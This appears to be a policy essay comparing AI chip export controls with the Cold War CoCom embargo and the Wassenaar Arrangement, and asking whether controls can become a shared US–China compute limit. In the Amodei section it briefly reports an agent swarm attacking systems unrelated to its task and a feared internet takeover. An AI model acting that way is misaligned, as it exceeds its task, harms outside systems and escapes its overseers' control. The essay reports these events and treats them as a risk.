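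For chip controls, the registry would reveal differences, like the one at Megaspeed, between the chips a company has bought and the chips inspectors can find. For a training limit, it would show inspectors how many chip-hours a site has available, the starting point for compute accounting. Officials would still need customer checks to identify remote users and some way to verify the chips' work to identify training runs. Owners would also have to register the millions of chips already sold.

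Chip controls can make a training limit easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart note that when export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, fewer governments have to take part in inspections. Smuggling makes verification harder because it puts chips where no registry will list them. A single cluster of 660,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 18 days. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners, but governments that adopted a training cap now would first have to find them.

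## What the Cold War embargo and its country-neutral successor achieved

From 1949, the United States coordinated export controls with its Western allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members agreed to withhold certain goods from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. Since 1996 it has coordinated them through CoCom's replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not aimed at any particular country and had Russia as a founding member. CoCom's record is evidence of how well a group of states can keep technology from a named rival, while Wassenaar's shows what happens to controls when a rival helps write them.

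### Lists, vetoes and exceptions

CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. It was not based on a treaty, and its members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. The chapter *Multilateral Export Control Policy* in *Technology and East-West Trade*, a 1979 study for Congress, concludes that the members probably had only a gentlemen's agreement. Their representatives met in Paris and kept their work secret, partly because publicity might have forced some governments to leave.

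The committee kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Most of the arguments concerned the industrial list, which had three parts:

- **List I** held goods that members agreed not to sell to Communist countries unless CoCom granted an exception.
- **List II** held goods that members could sell in limited quantities.
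- **List III** held goods that members could sell if they watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale to CoCom.

List II was a limit on quantity and List III a check on end use, but both applied only to buyers in Communist countries, so the whole system was actor-based.

Decisions had to be unanimous. If a French company wanted to sell a List I computer to Poland, its request went to a weekly meeting in Paris, where any member could block it. According to a CIA paper on the committee, unanimity made the controls more effective when the members agreed on them, but gave each member a veto over the whole operation when their security and trade interests diverged.

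Members approved more and more exceptions, whose value rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. Washington had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo, but American companies were responsible for about half of the requests, partly because the United States led the world in computers, which were among the goods most often on the list. European governments complained that Washington delayed their companies' sales while approving similar American ones. Japanese or Dutch officials might feel the same today, now that the Commerce Department has approved large chip sales to China.

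In the embargo's early years, Washington had a lot of leverage over its allies. It gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid in 1949, when Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth only $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for ending aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the Communist bloc. No president ever ended a country's aid under the act, partly because presidents could cite CoCom's exceptions as grounds for continuing it. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and American leverage was shrinking. But the allies stayed in CoCom for almost forty more years, so they evidently saw some value in it.

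### China and the Soviet Union

CoCom's controls covered China from 1950. According to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, the American diplomat Troy Perkins thought in November of that year that a full economic war on China would require a complete embargo, and that the United States would have only a "marginal effect" by acting alone. He also worried about the strain on Britain in Hong Kong and on France in Indochina.

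After China entered the Korean War, the allies set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, whose list of forbidden goods was longer than the one for the Soviet Union. Officials called the gap the "China differential". According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, CoCom was preparing for a long technological contest with another superpower, while ChinCom was punishing China for its part in the war. Japan repeatedly opposed the differential, and Britain abandoned it in May 1957. Other members soon followed, and the same controls then applied to China and the Soviet Union.

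The embargo had once been stricter on China than on the Soviet Union, but by the 1980s this had reversed. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for exports of embargoed goods to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. China, by then a rival of the Soviet Union, got easier terms.

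China's treatment therefore depended more on its relations with the West than on what its buyers planned to do with a machine. A computer considered too dangerous to sell to a Chinese factory in 1955 might have been acceptable thirty years later, even though computers had become far more powerful. A list of targets is easy to revise in this way. That is useful for strategic denial, because rivals change, but it makes the controls a poor guide to how dangerous an item is in itself.

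### Strategic embargo and economic warfare

The political scientist Michael Mastanduno distinguishes two strategies for a group like CoCom. In a **strategic embargo**, states withhold goods that would contribute directly to an adversary's military strength. In **economic warfare**, they withhold a much wider range of goods to weaken the economy that supports the adversary's military. Both differ somewhat from sanctions, because CoCom's members wanted the Soviet Union to be weaker however it behaved and weren't offering to lift the controls in return for better behavior.

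*Economic Containment* (Mastanduno, 1993) describes CoCom's first decade as the rise and demise of economic warfare. The length of the embargo list fits that description. By one estimate, the list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958, then settled at around 150. These counts are only a rough guide to the embargo's scope, because a single entry could cover one kind of lathe or a whole class of electronics.

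The same distinction applies to AI chips. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) recall in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that Sullivan described the Biden administration's policy as a "high fence around a small yard", meaning tight controls on a few technologies with military uses, which is a strategic embargo. The Democratic senators who opposed H200 sales objected partly because the sales would strengthen China's economy, which is closer to an argument for economic warfare.

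AI chips are hard to fit into either category. A fighter's jet engine has one obvious use, but the same data centre can serve a hospital and a weapons laboratory. If AI improves productivity in most industries, denying chips to every company in China would weaken its whole economy, even if Washington were concerned only about its military. In *The New Normal of US-China Economic Warfare* (2025), Lind and Mastanduno expect a long campaign of economic warfare in which allies may become less willing to cooperate. CoCom's first decade also suggests that allied support may weaken, since the allies cut the embargo list sharply after the Korean War.

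### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules took place between 1982 and 1984, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled milling machines for shaping ship propellers. The American government believed the machines made Soviet submarines quieter and therefore much harder to track.

The machines cost about $17 million, and the damage they did to American security is unclear. Some estimates put it at $30 billion, which would be a powerful argument for strict controls, but The Foreign Service Journal's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* traces that figure mainly to an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines.

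The case is better evidence about enforcement. CoCom had about 14 staff in the 1980s and no inspectors. According to the CIA paper, CoCom's greatest weakness was probably that it relied on exporters to report their own sales and on governments to pass on the applications. A dishonest company could leave a sale unreported or describe a machine as a simpler one. Members didn't find out about the propeller machines until after the Soviet Union had them.

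The punishment came from national governments. Norwegian police investigated and learned that a French company, Forest-Liné, had sold the Soviet Union tens of millions of dollars' worth of milling machines for making aircraft parts. The authorities then arrested four of its executives. The US House of Representatives moved to ban Toshiba's products from American military stores. This was a serious threat to Toshiba because it had many American customers, but would have had little effect on a company without any.

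Enforcement of the chip controls has the same weakness, since BIS depends heavily on what sellers and data centres tell it. But a milling machine can make propellers for decades, so eight of them may have been enough to improve a whole fleet, whereas eight AI chips are almost useless for training a large model, and even 100,000 become outdated within a few years. The sale of chipmaking machines is a closer parallel to the Toshiba case, because one successful breach could help a country produce its own chips for a long time.

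### The effect on Soviet technology

Many accounts describe CoCom as a success. ChinaTalk's history concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* agrees that the controls succeeded, but partly because the Soviet and Chinese economies traded so little with the West. China now trades much more with the West.

The Soviet government lobbied hard against the controls and put great effort into evading them. The Foreign Service Journal considers the lobbying perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that the controls were effective. In a 1982 report, the CIA estimated that about 70% of the militarily useful Western technology the Soviet Union acquired came through its intelligence services. In one case, these services bought an American VAX computer through front companies and moved it through South Africa, West Germany and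 Sweden before American authorities intervened.

The 70% figure supports both sides. The Soviet Union would hardly have used thousands of agents to get technology that it could buy legally, so the embargo must have blocked many purchases. But it also means that a lot of technology got through. A stolen computer was worth less than a purchased one, because it came without the manufacturer's support and often without reliable manuals. The embargo probably made Western technology slower and more expensive to use, even when it failed to keep that technology out.

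Other scholars think the Soviet system did more harm to Soviet computing than CoCom did. Central planners gave factories little incentive to innovate, and officials interfered in science for ideological reasons. Soviet leaders also chose to copy IBM's computers rather than develop their own designs, which left their industry permanently behind IBM. On this view, the Soviet Union would have fallen behind in computing even with free trade, though perhaps not as far.

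It is very hard to say how much of the Soviet Union's lag behind the West CoCom caused, because nobody can observe a Soviet Union that traded freely with the West. A sensible test would be how many years CoCom added to the Western lead. American controls at the height of the Cold War were meant to secure a lead over the Soviet Union, according to Phenomenal World's review of a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige. Controls with that aim can succeed even if the rival eventually gets every controlled item.

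The same controls would probably slow China less than they slowed the Soviet Union. China has a large private technology industry, already makes some AI chips, and trades heavily with the countries that would have to refuse it chips. CoCom's record is therefore reasonable evidence that allied controls can slow a rival for decades, but weak evidence that they would slow China as much.

### The end of CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

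CoCom ended because its members no longer shared an enemy. By the spring of 1990, Western Europeans saw a much smaller Soviet threat, although a National Academies delegation visiting Europe that spring met almost nobody who wanted to abolish export controls completely. In November 1993 the seventeen members agreed to close CoCom, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept using its lists in their national laws until they could agree on a replacement.

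The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced the embargo, included several countries the embargo had targeted. According to the arrangement's own history, Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995. The first plenary meeting, in April 1996, ended without full agreement, but 33 founding members adopted the basic text in July. The arrangement now has 42 members and has never included China.

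The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Its stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree to control the items on two common lists, but the decision to allow or refuse a sale is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State".

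Members must tell each other about the export licences they refuse to non-members. For most dual-use goods, they report totals twice a year. For sensitive goods, they report each refusal within 60 days. Suppose Germany refuses to sell a sensitive laser to a country outside the arrangement, and two years later Italy approves an essentially identical sale. Italy must tell every other member within 60 days. Germany can complain, but no member can block the sale.

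| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet Union, its allies and China | No state or group of states |
| Status | Informal agreement | Written but not legally binding |
| Who decides on the sale of a listed item | All members together, for embargoed items | The exporting member |
| What one member's objection can do | Block the sale | Block a change to the lists, but not a sale |
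| Information about refused sales | Members discuss each request beforehand | Members report refusals afterwards |
| Limits on a member's own use | None | None |

The fourth row matters most for what came later. Under CoCom, any member government could veto an export of an embargoed item. Wassenaar removed that veto but kept the rule that members make all joint decisions by consensus, so one government can block a new control.

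### Russia as a member

Russia's commitment was limited from the beginning. According to a footnote to the founding text, Russia, Ukraine and France regarded the dual-use list as a reference to help them select goods, rather than a promise to control everything on it. The members still managed to revise the lists for about 25 years. In 2013, for example, they added software for breaking into computers.

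After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, agreement became much harder. In 2022 and 2023 members proposed controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and AI chips, but Russia blocked them, and only minor and editorial changes passed. The duty to report refusals doesn't cover sales to Russia, because it applies only to sales to non-members and Russia is a member.

Governments that wanted the new controls adopted them on their own. Spain restricted some quantum computers, the Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment, and the United States restricted AI chips. From 2024, Britain, Canada and others adopted similar national rules. These governments therefore still coordinate, but without the common list, shared reports or formal meetings that Wassenaar was supposed to provide.

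Admitting Russia is only part of the explanation for these problems, because the group's purpose also changed. The founders were trying to manage the spread of arms around the world, and they needed Russia as a member to do that. Without it, the group would have had no influence over Russian exports in the 1990s, when Western governments were worried about the sale of Soviet weapons. Russia's membership became an obstacle when the founders wanted to use the same body against it, and a group that excluded Russia could have updated its lists more easily after 2022.

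### Chip controls outside Wassenaar

The American chip rules of October 2022 could not easily have gone through Wassenaar even if Russia had agreed. They were openly aimed at China, and Wassenaar's founding text rules out controls directed against a particular state. Reaching consensus among 42 governments would also have taken a long time and given Chinese buyers plenty of warning.

Washington could also coordinate with just a few countries, because most advanced chipmaking equipment comes from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on some of ASML's machines followed in September. The Congressional Research Service's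 *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes several recent American attempts to coordinate with small groups of like-minded states, and this was probably the most important one for AI.

A group of three can agree much faster than a group of 42, and each member can do serious damage to a rival's plans. But the smaller group has no permanent committee, and each government interprets the understanding for itself. The United States also now has the foreign direct product rule, which it lacked in 1950 and which lets it restrict many foreign-made goods whether or not the country that makes them agrees. The rule makes cooperation less necessary in the short run, but it may also make allies less willing to cooperate, especially if they think American companies are getting better terms.

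A larger coalition led by the United States, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 to secure supplies for AI. According to KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the first meeting but did not sign its declaration. By June 2026 both had joined, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 members, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips, was not on that list.

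### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the State Department's announcement and the full text. The signatories agree to protect technologies that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage" over the signatories. This goes beyond a strategic embargo in Mastanduno's sense, because it covers economic power as well as military strength.

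The declaration is much weaker than CoCom. It contains no list of goods, no common licensing rule and no procedure for objecting to another member's sale. Signatories affirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", which leaves each free to choose its own. Five working groups are supposed to turn the shared principles into practice. The text doesn't name China, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokeswoman responded by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings".

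The most important country that did not sign was the Netherlands, where ASML is based. A coalition that hopes to control chipmaking needs the Dutch government more than it needs most of the ten that signed. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected the Netherlands to sign the following week with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

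Singapore's position shows how little the declaration changed. It signed on 15 November as a partner in protecting sensitive technology. Four days later, the new BIS licence requirement for Singapore took effect because of the risk of diversion there. CoCom members trusted one another at least enough to apply the embargo only to outsiders, whereas the United States is now asking Singapore to help protect the supply chain while treating it as a diversion risk.

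While the coalition discussed who should have the technology, the United States was also talking directly to China about AI safety. According to VOA, the two governments planned to use a summit in Shenzhen that week to work out how to warn each other about AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. An emergency channel they had discussed in September was not yet operating.

### Controls on transfers, not on use

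Wassenaar dropped CoCom's targets and is country-neutral on paper, but it governs the transfer of goods from one country to another, so it is not an activity-based control. Its rules do not stop a member from building an enormous supercomputer for its own weapons laboratory, or an American company from training a very large model at home. Each member can also make its licensing as actor-based as it wishes, since it may refuse every Chinese buyer and approve every German one.

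Neither regime is good evidence about whether states would obey a compute cap, which would require them to give up a capability of their own. CoCom's members gave up some sales, and Wassenaar's members give up some secrecy about their licences. The naval treaty of 1922, which required its members to scrap their own warships, is a closer precedent.

Wassenaar's history is more relevant to who can change a limit once it exists. Russia's objections in 2022 and 2023 show how easily a consensus rule can let controls fall behind the technology. The same could happen under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which lets either the United States or China block a lasting change to its FLOP limits.

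The comparison isn't exact, because Russia had nothing to gain from tighter controls on goods that other members no longer wanted to sell it, whereas a lower compute cap would bind both rivals equally. If each government feared that the other might build something neither could control, each would have its own reason to vote for the lower limit. But a government that didn't share that fear, or that thought it was about to win, could block the change as easily as Russia did.

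## Can one set of rules serve both purposes?

One rule can serve both strategic denial and the reduction of catastrophic risk only where the two purposes require the same decision, and they often require different ones. Strategic denial means keeping a rival behind while leaving domestic laboratories free. Reducing catastrophic risk means stopping every dangerous training run, including those at domestic laboratories. A government that thinks it is about to win a technology race has little reason to accept that limit on itself, even if it binds the rival equally.

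### Four cases

| Case | Strategic denial | Reducing catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| A German company orders 100,000 H100s for Frankfurt | Sell, and keep Chinese customers out | Sell, but limit or license what the company trains |
| An American laboratory plans a 10^28 FLOP run in Texas | Encourage it | Stop it, or license it after a safety review |
| A Shanghai university wants chips for a 10^23 FLOP run | Refuse | Usually allow it |
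| China offers to obey a cap of 10^26 FLOP if the United States does too | Probably refuse | Accept, if inspectors can verify it |

The German order causes the least trouble. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about four months, and Germany's friendship with the United States doesn't make the resulting model safe. But Washington could sell the chips with a condition on large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment wanted the United States to use chips as leverage with other countries, and Washington could use that leverage to get such a condition accepted. The German company might fairly complain if its American competitors had no similar duty.

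The two purposes clash over the Texas run. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On that view, a bigger American model is part of the defence. For someone who fears loss of control, the Texas run is the one in the table that most needs stopping. A six-month safety review would give up six months of the lead, so officials would have to choose between the two purposes.

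The Shanghai university could finish its run in about 12 days with 100 H100s. Refusing those chips adds almost nothing to the American lead, though Sullivan's standard of "as large of a lead as possible" still favours refusal. Three of the four proposed caps would not restrict the run, and Scher and colleagues' draft would allow it with monitoring. The main exception is a model trained on biological sequences. President Biden's executive order required a report for such models at this size, and the concern applies equally to a university in Boston.

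The equal cap is hypothetical, but it separates the purposes most clearly. American developers would keep their extra chips and could use them to run experiments or serve more customers, but could no longer use them to train larger models than China's. Someone who wants the lead for its own sake should refuse the cap, unless they expect to lose the lead soon anyway. Scher and colleagues should accept it, since their draft binds both countries. A government that justified its chip controls by safety would have trouble explaining why it refused a verifiable equal cap.

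### Slowing down behind a lead

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to restrain American laboratories and keep denying chips to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on developers to slow how quickly they make models more capable. His first reason is that AI has begun to help build its successors, which has sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. His second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

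Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
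2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law or other law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Where Amodei states his goal, he links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of AI companies circulated. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with Amodei. President Trump did not, and Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that he phoned Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to say that the United States must beat China and that fears about AI were a "hoax".

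Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law to bind American developers. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Unlike export controls, such a law could restrain the run in Texas. But Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to talk to China "while also holding the line on export controls". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he supports limits on chipmaking equipment for China and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

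The size of a country's lead limits how much it can slow down alone without falling behind. Suppose that China is six months behind the United States, roughly Scher and colleagues' estimate from 2025, and that both countries' developers normally advance at the same speed. If only the Americans drop to half speed, after a year they will have made six months of progress and the Chinese twelve. The Americans will have gained six months for safety work, equal to the lead they started with, and used up that lead.

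If chip controls hold Chinese developers to three-quarters of full speed, the gap takes two years to close and the slowdown gains a year. This is a good but limited argument that the two kinds of control can support each other, because denying chips to developers abroad gives regulators more time to impose limits at home. If Amodei's extra two years are necessary, the lead has to be much longer than six months, or China has to slow down too. If both countries went at half speed, the gap would not close and the extra time would not run out.

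The argument also assumes that controls don't make anyone hurry. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to a similar assumption in Anthropic's strategy, which is to stay near the front of the field so that other companies copy its safety practices. He argues that this encourages them to race too. He also points out that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, admits a company can set a good example from second place. A country that holds its lead in order to be careful may likewise encourage its rivals to race.

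### Threatening to throttle chip supply

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, make a different case for combining the two. They argue that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten China's chip supply to get a deal that binds both countries. They treat the chip restriction as something to give up in exchange for a deal, whereas Amodei's plan keeps chip controls in place while the governments talk.

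Other supporters of export controls argue similarly that a country has no reason to call off a race it expects to win, so the United States should make sure China doesn't expect to win. They compare giving China equal compute before negotiating to scrapping weapons before signing an arms treaty. They add that most of the diplomatic damage to the United States from its controls came after 2022, and that easing the controls would not undo it.

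A simple model of the bargain helps to test this. Suppose that whichever country wins the race safely gets everything, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. A mutual slowdown avoids the catastrophe and divides the benefits. Let r be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, q China's estimate of its own chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and w the American estimate of America's chance. Then:

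- China accepts any share of at least (1 − r) × q.
- The United States concedes a share of at most 1 − (1 − r) × w.

A deal is possible only if the first number is no larger than the second. The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | r | q | w | Least China accepts | Most the US concedes | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect to win | 10% | 60% | 60% | 54% | 46% | No |
| Throttling lowers China's hopes | 10% | 40% | 60% | 36% | 46% | Yes |
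| Throttling also raises American hopes | 10% | 40% | 80% | 36% | 28% | No |
| Both expect to win but fear the race more | 40% | 60% | 60% | 36% | 64% | Yes |

The first row resembles the position in late 2026 as seen by Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he thought the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Throttling can help by changing that belief, as in the second row. Even then, the United States would concede at most 46%, which would leave China second, and Goldstein and Salib say China won't accept that permanently. To offer an equal split, Washington would have to settle for less than it expected to get by racing.

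In the third row, the same threat undermines itself by making the country that issues it more confident of winning. Greater fear of a catastrophe is more effective than throttling in this model, because it makes an equal split acceptable to both sides even though each still expects to win. This is a reason to work on shared evidence about the danger, though real governments may disagree about r as much as about who is ahead.

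A threat to withhold chips also works only on a government that wants them. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) said the H200 decision gave China access to important chips for little in return, and that China didn't want them. Bessent likewise spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders. Saying that China doesn't want the chips understates demand from Chinese companies, but Beijing decides how many they may import. A threat to withhold newer chips, chipmaking equipment or rented compute would probably be stronger.

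So far Washington has mostly traded chip access for money. According to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026), the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD got permission in August 2025 to resume some sales to China in exchange for giving the US government 15% of the revenue. President Trump had first asked for 20%. He later allowed H200 sales for 25%. Neither deal placed conditions on Chinese training runs. If Goldstein and Salib are right, the United States has been selling some of its bargaining power cheaply.

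### How Beijing reads a call to slow down

Two days after Amodei's first essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the calls for a slowdown. He said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development instead.

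Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, claimed more bluntly that Amodei's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, Mint reports. It also called his proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The charge is unfair as a description of the parts of his plan that would bind Anthropic itself. But he asked for a slowdown and tighter chip controls together, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the slowdown would lock in a lead the controls had helped create.

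*Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (QOSHE, May 2026) describes the same suspicion, voiced in private. Its American author mentioned to a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

The main weakness of using denial as leverage is that a threat gets a deal only if the target believes the pressure will stop once it complies. If Chinese officials think Washington would keep the controls anyway, slowing down would set them back and gain them no chips. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is some evidence that Washington will ease controls as part of a bargain, but a suspension that comes up for renewal every few months is a poor basis for giving up a major technology programme. People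 who put trust before leverage argue that the United States already has plenty of power over China, and that lifting some controls would restore part of the trust that imposing them destroyed.

Another danger is that the leading country never trades its lead for a treaty. Sullivan's 2022 speech presented the lead as the aim of the controls and did not offer to give it up. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's first essay, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Bauschard also asks why anyone should expect Washington to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

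Beijing is suspicious of American terms, but it has acknowledged the danger. China's cyberspace regulator has updated its AI safety framework to warn that the technology could advance beyond human control, and President Xi Jinping has repeatedly said that people must stay in charge of it. China might therefore accept a limit in which it had an equal say, though it has not proposed one.

### The US–China dialogue

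Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The two governments then announced talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and said the United Nations should have a central role.

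Neither text limits development. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and wouldn't change the balance of AI power between the two countries. It compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, such as the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. Those measures were voluntary but could be useful in a crisis. In 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

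The incident channel could nevertheless lead to rules on training. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which incidents to share. A federal version of the state laws' reporting duty would have to apply to American developers as well as foreign ones, which no chip control does. McGuire was less hopeful and thought the September results might be close to the most that the relationship allowed.

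The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent gave the clearest account of the agreement, saying both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would restrict both governments' conduct equally, as an activity-based rule does. But it concerns how armed forces use AI, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement after the talks.

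Chip policy proceeded separately. The Commerce Department's restrictions on remote access, announced three days earlier, took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy. At the wider summit that day, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). No account of either meeting mentions a limit on the size or speed of training runs.

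Some American politicians want much stricter limits. A few days after the Shenzhen meeting, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Based on the arithmetic above, a pause that bound only American laboratories would not serve either purpose for long unless China joined before the American lead ran out.

### Turning a denial rule into a shared limit

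The November 2026 rule does not list the steps China would have to take to get it lifted. A rule designed to achieve a shared limit would need at least five things that this one lacks.

- **A duty on its author.** The United States would have to apply the same training limit in Texas as it demanded in Shanghai. The speed limits in Amodei's proposed law could be a start, if Congress passed them and Washington then offered them to China as common terms.
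- **Conditions for lifting it.** The rule would have to list actions that China could actually take, such as declaring every site above 1,000 H100s and admitting inspectors, and state which chips it could buy once it had done so.
- **A judge other than the author.** If the Commerce Department alone decided whether China had complied, Beijing would expect the decision to follow the trade dispute of the month. A joint commission or an international agency would be more believable, though either could become deadlocked.
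- **Terms that let the rival draw level.** An equal ceiling would let China catch up with the United States and then hold both there. An equal rate of progress would preserve the American lead for as long as the agreement lasted, which is the deal Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject.
- **A penalty for the author.** As with Belfield's agreement, withholding American chips can't punish the United States. China would need some way to respond, perhaps by restricting its rare earth exports again.

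The two governments could make the exchange in stages, because neither will trust the other enough to do it all at once. China might declare its large clusters in return for one year's supply of chips, while the United States required its own laboratories to declare theirs. Limits on training could follow if inspectors confirmed the declarations. If either side stopped complying, the other would have lost only a year of restraint or one batch of chips.
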